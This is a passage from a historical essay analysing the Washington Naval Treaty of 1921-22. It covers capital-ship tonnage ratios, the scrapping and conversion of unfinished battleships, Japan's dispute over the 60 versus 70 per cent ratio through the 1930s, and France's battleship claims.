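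|---|---|---|---|
| Kept under the November proposal | 500,650 | 604,450 | 299,700 |
| Kept at first under the treaty | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 |
| New ships still to be completed | 65,200 | 70,000 | 0 |
| Older ships to go when the new ones are ready | 40,000 | 91,500 | 0 |
| Fleet after the exchange | 525,850 | 558,950 | 301,320 |

The treaty tonnages come from Salmond. The last line follows from them if both American ships displaced as much as the *Maryland* and both British ships reached the limit.

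Japan kept its battleship, but its strength relative to the United States declined. Its fleet would start at 60 per cent of the American one and fall to 57 per cent once the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia* were ready. It would return to 60 per cent only when new ships had replaced the old ones, under ceilings that the powers had meanwhile raised by 5 per cent. Among the ships that the negotiators counted as post-Jutland, the two countries went from one each to two for Japan and three for the United States.

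In May 1922 Austen Chamberlain, a member of the British cabinet, defended the new ships in the Commons (Hansard (1922)). He said Britain had accepted the original plan on condition that everyone else did so without qualification. Keeping the *Mutsu* disturbed the balance, he argued, and the Americans felt bound to finish two ships, so Britain had to build two to keep the agreed ratios. This makes little sense in terms of tonnage, since Britain already had more than the United States. Britain needed the two ships only if the ratio also applied to the newest vessels, which Hughes's four principles had not required.

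Even then, the balance depended on which ships counted as modern. In December 1922 Leo Amery gave the Commons the Admiralty's count of ships that embodied the lessons of Jutland (Hansard, 1922). The United States had three completed and two under construction, Japan had two, and Britain had only the *Hood*, which embodied them in part. By that count, the United States was ahead in modern ships before Japan was allowed to keep the *Mutsu*, and the equilibrium that Chamberlain thought Japan had disturbed did not exist.

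### Old ships and different tons

The American plan already allowed for age, without using a formula, by giving Britain extra tonnage for its older ships. The British ships were also smaller. The 22 that Britain kept at first under the treaty averaged about 26,400 tons, compared with 27,800 for the 18 American ships and 30,100 for the ten Japanese. During the December bargaining, Balfour argued that Britain was entitled to a higher total because its older ships were inferior. Hughes had in effect conceded this in his original lists, which treated Britain's larger total as parity and so counted a British ton as about 83 per cent of an American ton.

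The *Mutsu* settlement removed much of this allowance long before ship replacement was due to end it. On the treaty's figures, the British lead over the United States would fall from 16 per cent to 6 per cent when the four new ships entered service and the six old ones left it.

Negotiators could have made the discount a formal rule. American officers tried something similar in 1929, when Britain and the United States were seeking a way to compare cruisers. Braisted reports that Admiral Hilary Jones, the Navy's leading authority on arms limitation, valued a cruiser at the end of its 20-year life at 60 per cent of its original worth, while the General Board put it at 50 per cent. Jones also thought that ships lost value faster towards the end of their lives. If they lost it evenly, the Board's figure would make a ten-year-old cruiser worth three-quarters of a new one. The Board was sceptical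 of such calculations and still considered tonnage the most dependable measure. Since experts in one navy differed by ten percentage points on the value of an old cruiser, three governments were unlikely to have agreed on a figure for battleships in 1921.

Tonnage figures for the same ship could differ, because a warship's displacement depends on how much fuel, ammunition and stores it has on board, and in 1921 navies did not all calculate it in the same way. In late December The Spectator (1921) gave the *Mutsu*'s displacement as 40,000 tons, over 6,000 more than the figure in the treaty. The treaty adopted standard displacement, the weight of a ship fully manned and equipped for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. It also defined the ton, so that the limit of 35,000 tons for a new ship equalled 35,560 metric tons.

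Japan's totals show how much the choice could matter. The *Settsu* displaced only about 21,000 tons, so exchanging it for the *Mutsu* should have raised the Japanese fleet from 299,700 tons to roughly 312,500, but the treaty lists 301,320. The treaty must therefore have given some or all of the other nine ships lower tonnages than the Americans had in November, probably because the Japanese navy used a different basis. Without this difference of about 11,000 tons, the treaty would have shown Japan starting with 62 per cent of American strength, two percentage points higher than it did.

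Britain's total fell by 24,000 tons between the proposal and the treaty, although 21 of the 22 ships were the same. The British disclosed the reason at the Geneva naval conference of 1927: they had measured their ships in "legend" tons, the weights in the original design papers. Braisted puts the fleet at about 604,000 standard tons. The disclosure shocked the American delegation, even though the American proposal of November 1921 had put almost the same British ships at 604,450 tons.

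## The scrapping of ships under construction

Hughes's plan would have rid the three leading navies of 66 capital ships, plus Britain's four "new Hoods", with a combined displacement of about 1,878,000 tons. More than half of that tonnage belonged to ships that had not been finished. Harding and Hughes reach this total by counting new ships as if complete.

| Given up under the November proposal | United States | Britain | Japan |
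|---|---|---|---|
| New ships | 15 | 4 | 7 |
| Their tonnage if completed | 618,000 | 172,000 | 289,100 |
| Older ships | 15 | 19 | 10 |
| Their tonnage | 227,740 | 411,375 | 159,828 |
| Total tonnage | 845,740 | 583,375 | 448,928 |

Japan would also abandon its eight paper ships.

The bargain over the *Mutsu* in December changed the totals only slightly. Hughes reported the new totals to the French premier, Aristide Briand, in a message printed in the Morning Oregonian's *Notes by Which Mr. Hughes Brought France Back in Line Are Published* (1921). The three navies would now scrap 68 ships, totaling about 1,861,600 tons. Japan would still scrap 17 ships and the United States 30, but the American ships would now be 13 unfinished and 17 old ones instead of 15 of each. Britain had agreed to scrap four more old battleships, but the total rose by only two, evidently because Hughes subtracted the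 two new ships that Britain could now build.

### The disposal rules

The treaty text on ibiblio lists the ships that each power could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to dispose of all their other capital ships, "built or building".

A government could sink a condemned ship, break it up or turn it into a target, though it could keep only one target ship at a time. Breaking up a ship had to include its machinery, boilers, armour and plating. Within six months of the treaty's coming into force, the navy had to make the ship useless for war by removing the guns, ammunition, wireless and either the engines or the side armour and conning tower. It had to finish scrapping the ship within eighteen months of the treaty's coming into force. The treaty took effect when the powers deposited their ratifications on 17 August 1923, a year and a half after signing, so the final deadline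 fell in February 1925.

Article XIII barred turning a scrapped ship back into a warship. This ban applied even to a state at war, which could suspend most of its other treaty obligations. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but they were probably unnecessary, since a battleship is hard to hide and takes years to replace.

As one large exception to the scrapping, each power could convert two condemned ships into aircraft carriers "in order to effect economy". These could be up to 33,000 tons, while the limit for any other carrier was 27,000. They counted against the power's total carrier allowance, which had grown since November from 80,000 to 135,000 tons for the United States and Britain and from 48,000 to 81,000 for Japan.

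### What became of four hulls

The New York Shipbuilding Corporation launched the battleship *Washington* at Camden, New Jersey, on 1 September 1921. In December, when Hughes still expected to keep the ship, he told Briand that it and the *Colorado* were about 90 per cent complete. *Washington (BB-47)* (Cressman, 2016) puts the ship at 75.9 per cent when work stopped the following February. Hughes may have been thinking mainly of the *Colorado*, but the discrepancy shows a risk in the completion rule. On a ship of 32,600 tons, fourteen percentage points come to some 4,600 tons of credit.

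In November 1924 the US Navy towed the hull out to sea and spent several days trying to sink it. TIME's *Versunken* describes the tests, which included setting off 2,000-pound bombs in the water nearby, exploding charges that imitated torpedoes, and dropping armour-piercing bombs without explosive on the deck. The first day's explosions gave the ship a list of only three degrees. It sank on 25 November under 14-inch shellfire, and the Navy concluded that its battleships needed thicker decks and better protection underneath. Admiral Edward Eberle, the Chief of Naval Operations, kept the detailed results secret. He said that no other country was scrapping so modern a ship, so only the United States had had "the benefit of such experiment".

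He was wrong, because the Japanese navy had begun testing weapons on the battleship *Tosa* in June. The *Tosa* was larger than the *Washington*, and its builders had started it later. They launched it in December 1921, a month after Hughes had put it on the scrap list, and stopped work in February 1922. In the tests, mines and torpedo charges broke through the kind of underwater protection that most Japanese battleships had. One 16-inch shell fell about 25 metres short, continued underwater, went through three inches of armour and exploded in an engine room. The hole let in 3,000 tons of water.

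Japanese designers then set out to produce such hits on purpose. The Tides of History's *Japanese 16.1"/45 3rd Year Type Gun* (2020), drawing on the historians David Evans and Mark Peattie, traces the navy's Type 91 shell to the firing at the *Tosa*. Its fuze delayed detonation for 0.4 seconds after the shell struck the water, long enough for the shell to reach the ship. The navy also used the results to rebuild older ships and later to design the *Yamato* class. It sank the *Tosa* on 9 February 1925, about a week before the deadline. Both navies had obeyed the treaty while learning from the condemned ships how to make their remaining ones more dangerous.

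The *Lexington* was one of six American battlecruisers under construction. The US Navy chose to convert it and the *Saratoga* because they were the furthest along. The Navy had already spent about $6.7 million on each ship and expected each conversion to cost another $22.4 million, against $27.1 million for a new carrier. Each unfinished hull was therefore worth about $4.7 million to the Navy, or 70 per cent of what it had spent on it. According to a November 1924 cable in Papers Past, scrap dealers paid only $616,000 for the eleven unfinished ships that the United States destroyed, or 0.4 per cent of the $154 million they had cost.

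Reusing the hulls limited the carriers' design. According to a description of the *Saratoga* quoted by the National Park Service, the hull's dimensions, protection and engines were fixed before anyone planned a carrier. The designers had to accept features they might otherwise have changed, and did nearly all their work above the armoured deck. The converted ships had 16 per cent less hangar space than purpose-built carriers would have had. They also displaced about 36,000 tons, 3,000 over the special limit. The Americans justified the excess by a clause that let a navy add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack when it rebuilt a ship it had kept. The drafters had apparently meant this for later refits, but nobody challenged the American reading. The *Lexington* entered service in December 1927 and was lost in 1942 in the Battle of the Coral Sea, the first battle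 between carriers.

Japan chose the battlecruisers *Amagi* and *Akagi* for conversion to carriers and left the battleship *Kaga* to be scrapped. Navypedia recounts that the great earthquake of September 1923 damaged the *Amagi* beyond repair, and the navy completed the *Kaga* as a carrier instead. This was possible only because the *Kaga* had not yet been scrapped. Work on the ship had stopped nineteen months earlier, but the scrapping deadlines ran from the treaty's entry into force, and slow ratification had delayed that until barely two weeks before the earthquake. If the deadlines had run from the signing, the navy would have had to finish scrapping the *Kaga* by August 1923.

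### What the American spending bought

The Navy Department's accounts from 1924 allow a rough estimate of how much the unfinished ships had added to the American share before they were scrapped.

The eleven destroyed ships would have displaced 465,000 tons. Their total cost would have been $426 million, of which the government had spent $154 million, so by cost they were about 36 per cent finished. (Another version of the cable in Papers Past gives $462 million, which would make them 33 per cent finished; one figure probably has two digits swapped.) At 36 per cent, the United States would get credit for about 168,000 tons under the rule.

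Counting the eleven ships under construction raises the American fleet from 728,390 tons to about 896,000. Japan's completed fleet, with the *Mutsu* at 98 per cent and nothing for its less advanced ships, was about 493,000 tons. That is 55 per cent of the American figure with the eleven ships counted and 68 per cent without them. For an American fleet of 500,000 tons, the difference to Japan is about 63,000 tons, or nearly two battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. The actual effect was smaller because Hughes rounded Japan's share up to 60 per cent. He offered Japan 300,000 tons, whereas leaving out the eleven ships would have given it about 338,000.

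The $154 million the United States had spent on these ships took about one battleship off Japan's allowance. That was terrible value when a battleship like the *West Virginia* cost about $25 million. But Congress had voted for the ships in 1916 because it wanted a fleet, and by November 1921 the money was gone whatever Hughes did with the hulls. The ships may also have done more than improve the ratio by a few points. If the General Board was right that they had brought Japan to the conference table, they helped bring about the treaty itself.

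Stopping work was cheaper than finishing the eleven ships, which would have cost another $272 million. Officials expected to spend $28 million on destroying the old and new ships, including payments to contractors for cancelled work. (The other cable gives $25 million.) But this saved money only if Congress would otherwise have kept paying for the ships, which was far from certain.

The $154 million is hard to reconcile with the more than $330 million that Hughes told the conference his government had spent on the fifteen unfinished ships. The lower figure excludes four of those ships, the two battleships that the Navy completed and the two battlecruisers that became carriers. For both figures to be right, those four would have to account for about $178 million. Yet the *West Virginia* had cost only $15 million at its launch, and the two battlecruisers less than $7 million each. The Navy's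 final report, summarised in TIME's *18th Mensiversary*, also fits the lower figure. It put the total cost of 24 scrapped ships, ten of the eleven unfinished ones and fourteen old ones, at $197.4 million. Hughes's figure may have included contracts signed but not yet paid for. He was presenting the ships as a sacrifice and had reason to use the largest number available.

Under this rule, a government that expected a freeze would do best to concentrate its money on the ships nearest completion. One finished battleship earned as much credit as three that were each a third built, and cost about the same, but the finished ship stayed in the fleet, as the *Maryland* did, while the other three were scrapped. The American programme had spread its money over sixteen ships at once, which was sensible for building a fleet quickly but poor preparation for a treaty that kept only finished ships.

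### Whether the sacrifices were equal

Hughes assured Briand that Britain and Japan were scrapping ships "to an equivalent extent". The figures in his proposal roughly support this for Japan, but less so for Britain. Other measures give very different results.

| Measure of sacrifice | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnage given up in November, as a share of completed and listed new ships | 63% | 49% | 60% |
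| Older ships given up, as a share of the completed fleet | 31% | 40% | 35% |
| Ships of the current programme given up as capital ships, after December | 13 of 16 | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 |
| Unfinished tonnage to be destroyed when the treaty came into force | 465,000 | 0 | about 77,000 |

The November percentages give equal weight to ships at very different stages. All fifteen American ships were on the slips or afloat. Britain's four existed only as orders and drawings, on which it had spent a little money. Japan had only gathered material for two of its seven, the *Atago* and the *Takao*. If the four Japanese battlecruisers were all the same size, those two accounted for about 88,000 of Japan's 289,100 tons. The Americans also treated ships without keels inconsistently, counting Britain's four at full tonnage but leaving out eight that Japan had only planned. Counting those eight would have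 made Japan's sacrifice look larger than America's in proportion to its fleet.

In August 1923, as the treaty powers deposited their ratifications, Utah Digital Newspapers' *Turning Battleships Into Scrap-Heaps* reported that Britain had 24 old ships to scrap and no new ones. Japan had ten old ships and two new ones. The United States had eleven unfinished ships to destroy, with about six times the tonnage of Japan's two.

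The old ships were less of a loss than one would expect from their tonnage. The treaty's scrapping tables, in the copy at the National Library of New Zealand, list the American *Maine* as 20 years old, and so due for replacement, and the *Virginia* as 17. Sixteen old American battleships sold for a total of $954,000. Britain had disabled 18 of its 24 old ships before the treaty required it, and had already sold 17.

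Senator Williams of Mississippi made a similar point about the American fleet in March 1922 (Congressional Record, 1922). He read out a magazine article which argued that the treaty would take away only 4,000 tons of the United States' existing capital ships, while allowing it 135,000 tons of carriers. The first figure is right only if the pre-dreadnoughts are treated as worthless, which was harsh but not far wrong. On this view, the United States was mainly giving up ships it would have had in the future. The article estimated that the treaty navy would cost $50 million a year more than the existing one, but $120 million less than the navy the country would otherwise soon have had.

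Britain has a stronger claim to sacrifice than the scrap list alone suggests, because it gave up the largest share of its ships afloat. The old ships it scrapped included all its dreadnoughts up to the *King George V* class, many of them more useful than the pre-dreadnoughts that made up most of the American list.

How much Japan gave up depends on how seriously one takes its building plans. It kept two of the sixteen ships in its eight-eight programme as battleships, and the United States kept three of its own sixteen, so both gave up almost the same share of what they had meant to build. But Japan had spent almost nothing on eight of its ships, and it was unclear whether it could ever have paid for them.

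Hughes could call the sacrifices equivalent because he counted all tonnage alike, whether the ships were afloat, on the slipway or only designed. The United States gave up far more unfinished tonnage than the others, and had probably already spent far more money on it. Britain had no unfinished capital ships to give up, and by the time the treaty came into force it was the only one of the three powers that had started new ones.

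## What the freeze did to Japan

Japan had more building still ahead of it than either of the other two leading navies. The freeze set its baseline when its fleet was small compared with what its government had voted to build.

### Why the navy wanted 70 per cent

The Japanese navy's claim to 70 per cent of American strength predated most of its ships. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, uses Japanese naval records to follow the dispute over the claim through the 1920s. The version of his essay in Goldstein and Maurer traces the figure to 1907, when the government approved an Imperial National Defence Policy. By then the navy had adopted the United States as its "hypothetical enemy", the eight-eight fleet as its building plan and 70 per cent as its minimum. At first the navy used the hypothetical enemy mainly to obtain money from the treasury.

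The 70 per cent figure came from a rule of thumb. Japanese planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the defending fleet. Japan would therefore be safe with more than two-thirds of American strength, the line that its officers thought separated winning from losing. If Japan had 70 per cent, the Americans would have 1.43 times Japan's strength, slightly less than they needed. At 60 per cent, they would have 1.67 times, which was more than enough.

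American officers arrived at much the same threshold. Japanese intelligence concluded in 1920 that the US Navy wanted at least three ships to Japan's two for an advance across the Pacific. Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, the Japanese delegation's chief naval expert, said that the two navies' studies "tallied exactly", and that this was why the Americans insisted on a 60 percent ratio for Japan and the Japanese on 70 percent.

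The rule was crude because it reduced battle to tonnage and was based on the assumption that the United States could send its whole fleet across the Pacific. Asada thinks the attachment to 70 per cent became an obsession. But Japanese officers had some reason to take the threshold seriously, since their likely opponents did too.

### The two Katōs

Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō had won the money for the eight-eight fleet, but he was among the first to see that Japan could not afford it. In February 1919 he told a budget committee of the Japanese parliament that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, "we are simply not up to it". He ignored a navy committee's July 1921 resolution that Japan "absolutely requires" 70 per cent or more. Prime Minister Hara Takashi had chosen Katō to lead the delegation because he believed no civilian could restrain the navy.

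Katō Tomosaburō had concluded from the First World War that modern wars were contests between whole economies, so a fleet could be no stronger than the industry behind it. He believed Japan would lose such a contest with the United States and that its best defence was to avoid one. Hughes's proposal left him "dumbfounded", but he decided at once that Japan had to accept it. As one condition of accepting the 60 per cent ratio, he obtained a promise from Britain and the United States not to strengthen their bases in most of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong.

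The government had other reasons to settle. The economy shrank by more than 8 per cent in 1921, according to The National Interest, and Japan hoped for loans from Wall Street. The foreign minister, Uchida, told the Privy Council that Japan must not be isolated while the other powers stood together. Warren reported that the councillors understood the government would not insist on 70 per cent, and that none raised the point.

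Katō Kanji started from the same fact, American wealth, but reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that the United States could manage with a modest peacetime fleet because it could turn its industry to warships as soon as fighting began. Japan lacked that capacity, so it needed a large fleet from the start and an early victory. This is a good objection to Hughes's rule, because a count of existing ships leaves out the richer state's capacity to build more. A ratio of 60 per cent in peacetime might be far lower two years into a war. But the same reasoning makes Japan's prospects in any long war hopeless, whether it starts with 60 per cent or 70, and Katō Tomosaburō's answer was to avoid such a war.

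Katō Kanji also objected to the ratio because he believed that Japan, as a sovereign state, had a right to full equality, and that accepting 70 per cent was already the most it could concede. He cabled his dissent to the Naval General Staff in Tokyo behind the minister's back, but the minister had already secured the government's approval. According to a later Japanese account that Asada quotes, Katō Kanji shouted in tears on the day Japan accepted 60 per cent that war with America had begun.

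### From a snapshot to a rank

The treaty limited future fleets as well as those of 1922, so Japan could not hope to outgrow the ratio. In the treaty text on ibiblio, Article III bans any new capital ship that does not replace an old one. Article IV limits total replacement tonnage to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. Because no new ship could exceed 35,000 tons, these limits allowed fifteen ships of the largest size for each of the two bigger navies and nine for Japan.

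Japanese yards could build better capital ships within the allowance, but Japan would still have had only nine even if its economy had doubled. The treaty did not tie the shares to trade, population or national income. The only sure way to escape them was to end the whole agreement, which required two years' notice and could not happen before the end of 1936.

Japan's share was generous relative to its wealth. An online encyclopedia article, *Washington Naval Treaty*, puts Japan's gross domestic product when the talks began at 18 per cent of the American figure. Japan had kept up a fleet more than three times as large as its relative wealth would suggest because it was willing to spend a much larger share of that wealth. Under the freeze, it could no longer improve its position by making a greater effort than the Americans, who were making very little.

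Hughes had defended the 10 to 6 ratio in 1921 as a count of ships, but some Americans came to treat it as a principle. At the 1927 Geneva naval conference on cruisers and other smaller warships, Rear-Admiral Hilary Jones told the Japanese that the United States would have 10 to 6 in those ships too, by outbuilding Japan if necessary. He added that even 50 per cent would practically give Japan parity in its own waters. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State*, the Japanese government reminded Washington in 1929 that it had never committed itself to any ratio for these ships. When the London conference of 1930 gave Japan roughly 10 to 7 in them, the American senator Frederick Hale proposed a reservation describing this as a temporary expedient. According to Andrade, Hale's text called 10 to 6 the true measure of equality between the two navies.

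The cuts also affected personnel. The Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the one before. Katō Kanji, who took command of the main fleet in December 1926, tried to make up for the missing tonnage with relentless night exercises. In August 1927 four cruisers collided in the dark, causing 120 casualties. Katō told his commanders afterwards that they must train even harder, as the navy had done ever since it accepted the ratio.

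### Whether Japan would have passed 60 per cent without a treaty

Hughes argued that the only alternative to stopping was to compete. If he was right, the richest state would presumably have pulled further ahead, leaving Japan below 60 per cent. In 1928 a Japanese navy committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburō similarly judged the Washington treaty advantageous on the whole, because Japan was so much weaker than Britain and the United States that it gained by keeping them "tied down" to a ratio of 10 to 10 to 6. Supporters of naval limitation dominated the committee, but its report was confidential, so they had no need to flatter Hughes.

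Some historians, including Andrade, think that Japan would have passed 60 per cent without the treaty. Bruce Berkowitz suggests that the treaty may have made no difference, since domestic politics would have stopped the heavy spending anyway. John Maurer criticises Berkowitz's book *Calculated Risks* in Goldstein and Maurer.

Much of this disagreement is about which ships each legislature would have funded. The table below compares some possibilities, using the tonnages in the American proposal and excluding the older ships it listed for scrapping. "Three battleships" means the three furthest along in construction on each side: the *Colorado*, *Washington* and *West Virginia* for the United States, and the *Mutsu*, *Kaga* and *Tosa* for Japan.

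| Ships finished after November 1921 | United States, tons | Japan, tons | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States all 15, Japan three battleships | 1,118,650 | 413,300 | 37% |
| United States all 15, Japan the 7 listed new ships | 1,118,650 | 588,800 | 53% |
| United States none, Japan only the *Mutsu* | 500,650 | 333,500 | 67% |
| Three battleships each | 598,450 | 413,300 | 69% |
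| United States all 15, Japan the 7 and its 8 paper ships | 1,118,650 | about 940,000 | 84% |
| United States three battleships, Japan the 7 | 598,450 | 588,800 | 98% |

(The paper ships count at 44,000 tons each, about the size of the battlecruisers Japan had begun.)

Without the freeze, Japan would have fallen below 60 per cent of American strength only if Congress had paid for nearly all of its fifteen ships and Japan had not started the ships it had only planned. If Japan had finished its seven listed ships, it would have reached 60 per cent once Congress abandoned three or four of the fifteen.

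Without the freeze, Japan would have struggled to pay for its planned warships. Its naval budget for 1921 was about $240 million, at roughly two yen to the dollar. The United States would have needed $272 million, spread over several years, to finish the eleven ships it destroyed. Maintaining the eight-eight fleet would also have required two new ships every year indefinitely. At the American cost per ton, two ships of 44,000 tons would have cost about $80 million, a third of the 1921 naval budget, before counting sailors' pay or smaller ships such as destroyers. The earthquake of September 1923 would then have strained any programme still under way.

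The pace of building is harder to judge. In August 1921 Amery forecast that Japan would finish between two and three ships a year from 1925 to 1928, though the forecast may have been inflated. Maurer estimates that the three leading American battleships could have been ready within another eighteen months. He thinks seven other American ships would probably have been more than half finished after one more year of work. Congress would by then have found them harder to abandon.

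The United States could easily have afforded to finish the ships, but it was uncertain whether Congress would fund them. Congress's thrift in the years after the treaty is poor evidence of what it would have done if Japan had rejected Hughes's proposal in December 1921, because Harding had planned to use a refusal to win Congress over.

Cruisers, destroyers and submarines provide a better test, because no treaty limited their numbers until 1930. By then, on Katō Kanji's figures, Japan had 74 per cent of American strength in these types and more than 80 per cent in heavy cruisers, the largest kind, so the United States had not pulled away despite being richer. Congress was also in no hurry to build up to the limits set by the London treaty. Andrade describes a bill of May 1930 to reach them by 1936, at a cost of more than $500 million, on which Congress took no action.

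The comparison is imperfect. Cruisers are cheaper than battleships, and Congress could neglect them partly because the treaty had secured the American lead in battleships. Katō was also arguing a case. Still, this is the closest thing to an experiment in what the two parliaments did when they were free to build, and it supports Andrade. Without a treaty, Japan would probably have had more than 60 per cent of American battleship strength for some years in the 1920s. But it could barely have afforded to keep that position, and the United States could have outbuilt it whenever Congress became alarmed. The freeze very likely left Japan with a smaller share of the total than it would otherwise have had, but saved it money and gave it a period of safety. Takahashi Korekiyo, who was finance minister and then prime minister, told the Diet that the conference allowed the government to cut military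 spending and have a little left over.

### From the London treaty to the common upper limit

Katō Tomosaburō became prime minister in June 1922 and died in August 1923. He had hoped to put civilians in charge of the Navy Ministry and to bring the Naval General Staff firmly under the ministry's control, but achieved neither. Six months before his death, the government adopted a revised defence policy in which it predicted that a clash with the United States would come sooner or later. Katō Tomosaburō's followers, mostly in the Navy Ministry, became known as the "treaty" faction. Katō Kanji led the "fleet" faction, which was strongest in the Naval General Staff.

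The factions clashed over the London conference. In November 1929, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, the cabinet of Hamaguchi Osachi decided to seek 70 per cent of American strength in smaller warships as a whole, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. The compromise gave Japan just under 70 per cent overall and submarine parity with the United States, but at 52,700 tons. It set Japan's heavy cruiser ratio at 60 per cent, though the Americans promised to delay three of theirs, which would keep Japan's actual ratio above 70 per cent until 1936.

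Wakatsuki Reijirō, the former prime minister who led the delegation to London, thought he had won nearly everything. Katō Kanji, by now chief of the Naval General Staff, called the result "only the crust of a pie without filling". He was partly right about which ships mattered. With battleships fixed at 60 per cent, the navy had planned to wear down the American fleet with submarines and heavy cruisers as it crossed the Pacific, so that the two sides would meet on more equal terms. The Washington ratio had made these ships more valuable to Japan, and the London treaty limited them too. In a telegram in the U.S. State Department's records, he already described 70 per cent as a retreat from parity.

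Hamaguchi overruled the Naval General Staff with the emperor's encouragement, and Japan signed on 22 April 1930. An assassin shot Hamaguchi that November, and he later died of the wound. From 1933 a new navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, pushed the leading officers of the treaty faction into early retirement.

The government then turned against ratios altogether. At the start of February 1934 the American ambassador, Joseph Grew, reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that the foreign minister, Hirota, had told the Diet he doubted whether it was rational to limit navies by ratio, or whether an agreement on that basis would help world peace. By November Japan was asking for a common upper limit for all navies, which each country could build up to or stay below. This would have abolished the ranking without necessarily changing the size of any fleet. Grew thought the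 Japanese public had come to demand parity "in principle if not in fact".

In Papers Past, a speaker defending the policy disputed the old argument that the existing ratio gave Japan equality in its own waters. He said this argument assumed that an American fleet might fight in the western Pacific but never that a Japanese fleet might fight in the eastern Pacific. He also appealed to prestige. His reasoning differed from the navy's earlier case. Since 1907, planners who wanted only to defend the western Pacific had asked for 70 per cent. Parity made sense for a navy that wanted to operate much further from home, or for a country that objected to the ranking itself.

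Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. In a despatch that month, Grew (1934) doubted that Japan could afford what it was demanding. The army and navy were taking about 47 per cent of the national budget, and he expected the national debt in 1936 to be nearly as large as the country's annual income had been in 1930. He advised the US government to hold to the ratio and build up to the treaty limits, and predicted that Japan would compromise before it let a naval race begin. Instead, Japan walked out of the next naval conference in 1936 and later began building the *Yamato* class, battleships far larger than the treaty had allowed.

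### The ratio and Manchuria

In July 1930 the Supreme Military Council formally told the emperor that the navy opposed keeping the London treaty beyond 1936. Fourteen months later, in September 1931, the Japanese army attacked in Manchuria, in north-east China, partly to weaken the civilian government at home. This timing is evidence against treating Japan's break with the naval treaties, which came three years after the attack, as a by-product of the army's rise. Saitō Makoto, an admiral who had led the delegation to Geneva and was prime minister in 1933, traced the navy's unrest that year to Katō Kanji's hostility to what Katō Tomosaburō had done at Washington.

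But the navy's hostility had not been enough to sway the government before 1931. Most naval officers had wanted 70 per cent in 1921, but the government accepted 60, and in 1930 it signed the London terms over the opposition of the Naval General Staff. Afterwards politicians became less willing to overrule the armed forces. In May 1932 young naval officers took part in the murder of another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi; three of those involved in the plot came from the Academy classes hit hardest by the 1922 cuts. The army had meanwhile shown in Manchuria that defying the cabinet could be popular. Grew passed on a colleague's view that the navy longed to match the army's deeds to keep its standing with the public. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's publicity, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and Manchuria and set out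 to regain it from mid-1933. By February 1935 the Tokyo correspondent of The Times, in a cable preserved in Papers Past, reported that even moderates accepted the end of the treaty because they hoped that removing the "obnoxious ratio" would calm the navy.

The crisis in Manchuria also weakened American commitment to the treaty. In early 1932 the Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, argued publicly that if one of the Washington agreements failed, the others would too. *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, published by JACAR, Japan's official archive of Asian historical records, describes this as a warning that the United States might consider itself free to fortify its Pacific islands.

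A 70 per cent ratio in 1922 would probably not have satisfied Katō Kanji, who decided in the late 1920s that even 70 was too little and whose faction gained strength after the 1930 London treaty gave Japan almost exactly that. But fewer officers might have followed him. Even officers who supported the treaties, including Nomura's committee, believed that Japan needed 70 per cent in the smaller ships, so the fleet faction could draw on a grievance that nearly the whole navy shared. The navy wanted to leave the treaty because of the ratio, but the timing owed more to the collapse of civilian control. A cabinet as strong as Hamaguchi's would probably have sought another compromise at the next conference, as his had in 1930.

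## What the freeze did to France and to states outside the treaty

France fell behind in capital ships because of the war. When it mobilised in August 1914, it had five *Normandie*-class battleships under construction, and work on them largely stopped as the army took the men and materials. By late 1921 the French navy had seven dreadnoughts, all designed before the war, and had not completed a capital ship since 1916.

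According to the U.S. State Department's record, Hughes told Ambassador Jusserand on 5 December 1921 that he would not discuss the French share until the three powers still able to build against each other had settled theirs. He already had a memorandum from Admiral de Bon on the state of the French navy, which he described as a narration of the situation, not a proposal.

### Ten battleships

In mid-December, just as the three larger powers reached agreement, the French delegates proposed building ten battleships of 35,000 tons each, starting in 1926. That would have given France 350,000 tons by 1936, more than Japan's 315,000. The Spectator could not tell whether the claim was purely formal. A dispatch in the Hokitika Guardian, *France's Big Naval Proposal*, suggests that it largely was. France wanted to rank third among the naval powers, but its representatives admitted privately that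 they did not intend to build such a navy. One delegate suggested an open agreement for a fleet larger than Japan's, with a secret promise not to build it.

The other delegations took the request seriously because they had to plan years ahead for a French right to build, whether or not France meant to use it. Italy said it would have to match whatever France built, which would have added about 700,000 tons to the fleets of Europe. Britain feared a combination of the two and calculated that it would need seven new ships at the end of the building holiday.

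### Hughes's arithmetic

Hughes bypassed the delegates and appealed directly to Aristide Briand, the French premier, who had left Washington. According to the text in the Morning Oregonian, he told Briand that France's attitude would determine whether the naval agreement succeeded, since the three-power bargain depended on a suitable arrangement with France and Italy. He then applied the rule of existing strength to the French fleet.

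France had seven dreadnoughts, totaling about 164,500 tons. Hughes wrote that if France cut them in the same proportion as the United States, it would keep 102,000 tons. If it could also count its pre-dreadnoughts, which the Americans had left out when calculating their own cut, it would start from 221,000 tons and keep 136,000. Hughes instead proposed letting France keep all seven dreadnoughts, with a limit of 175,000 tons, over 70,000 more than the 102,000 it would keep under the American proportion.

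Cutting France from 164,500 tons to 102,000 would be a reduction of 38 per cent, but Hughes also wrote of a reduction of "over 40 per cent" in dreadnought strength. A 40 per cent cut would have left France only 98,700 tons. He was probably describing two different cuts. He put American scrapping at about 322,000 tons, excluding pre-dreadnoughts, and the United States was keeping nearly 526,000, so the American reduction was 38 per cent. *A Frank Statement*, the Evening Post's summary of the letters, gives 40 per cent as the reduction for the three powers together.

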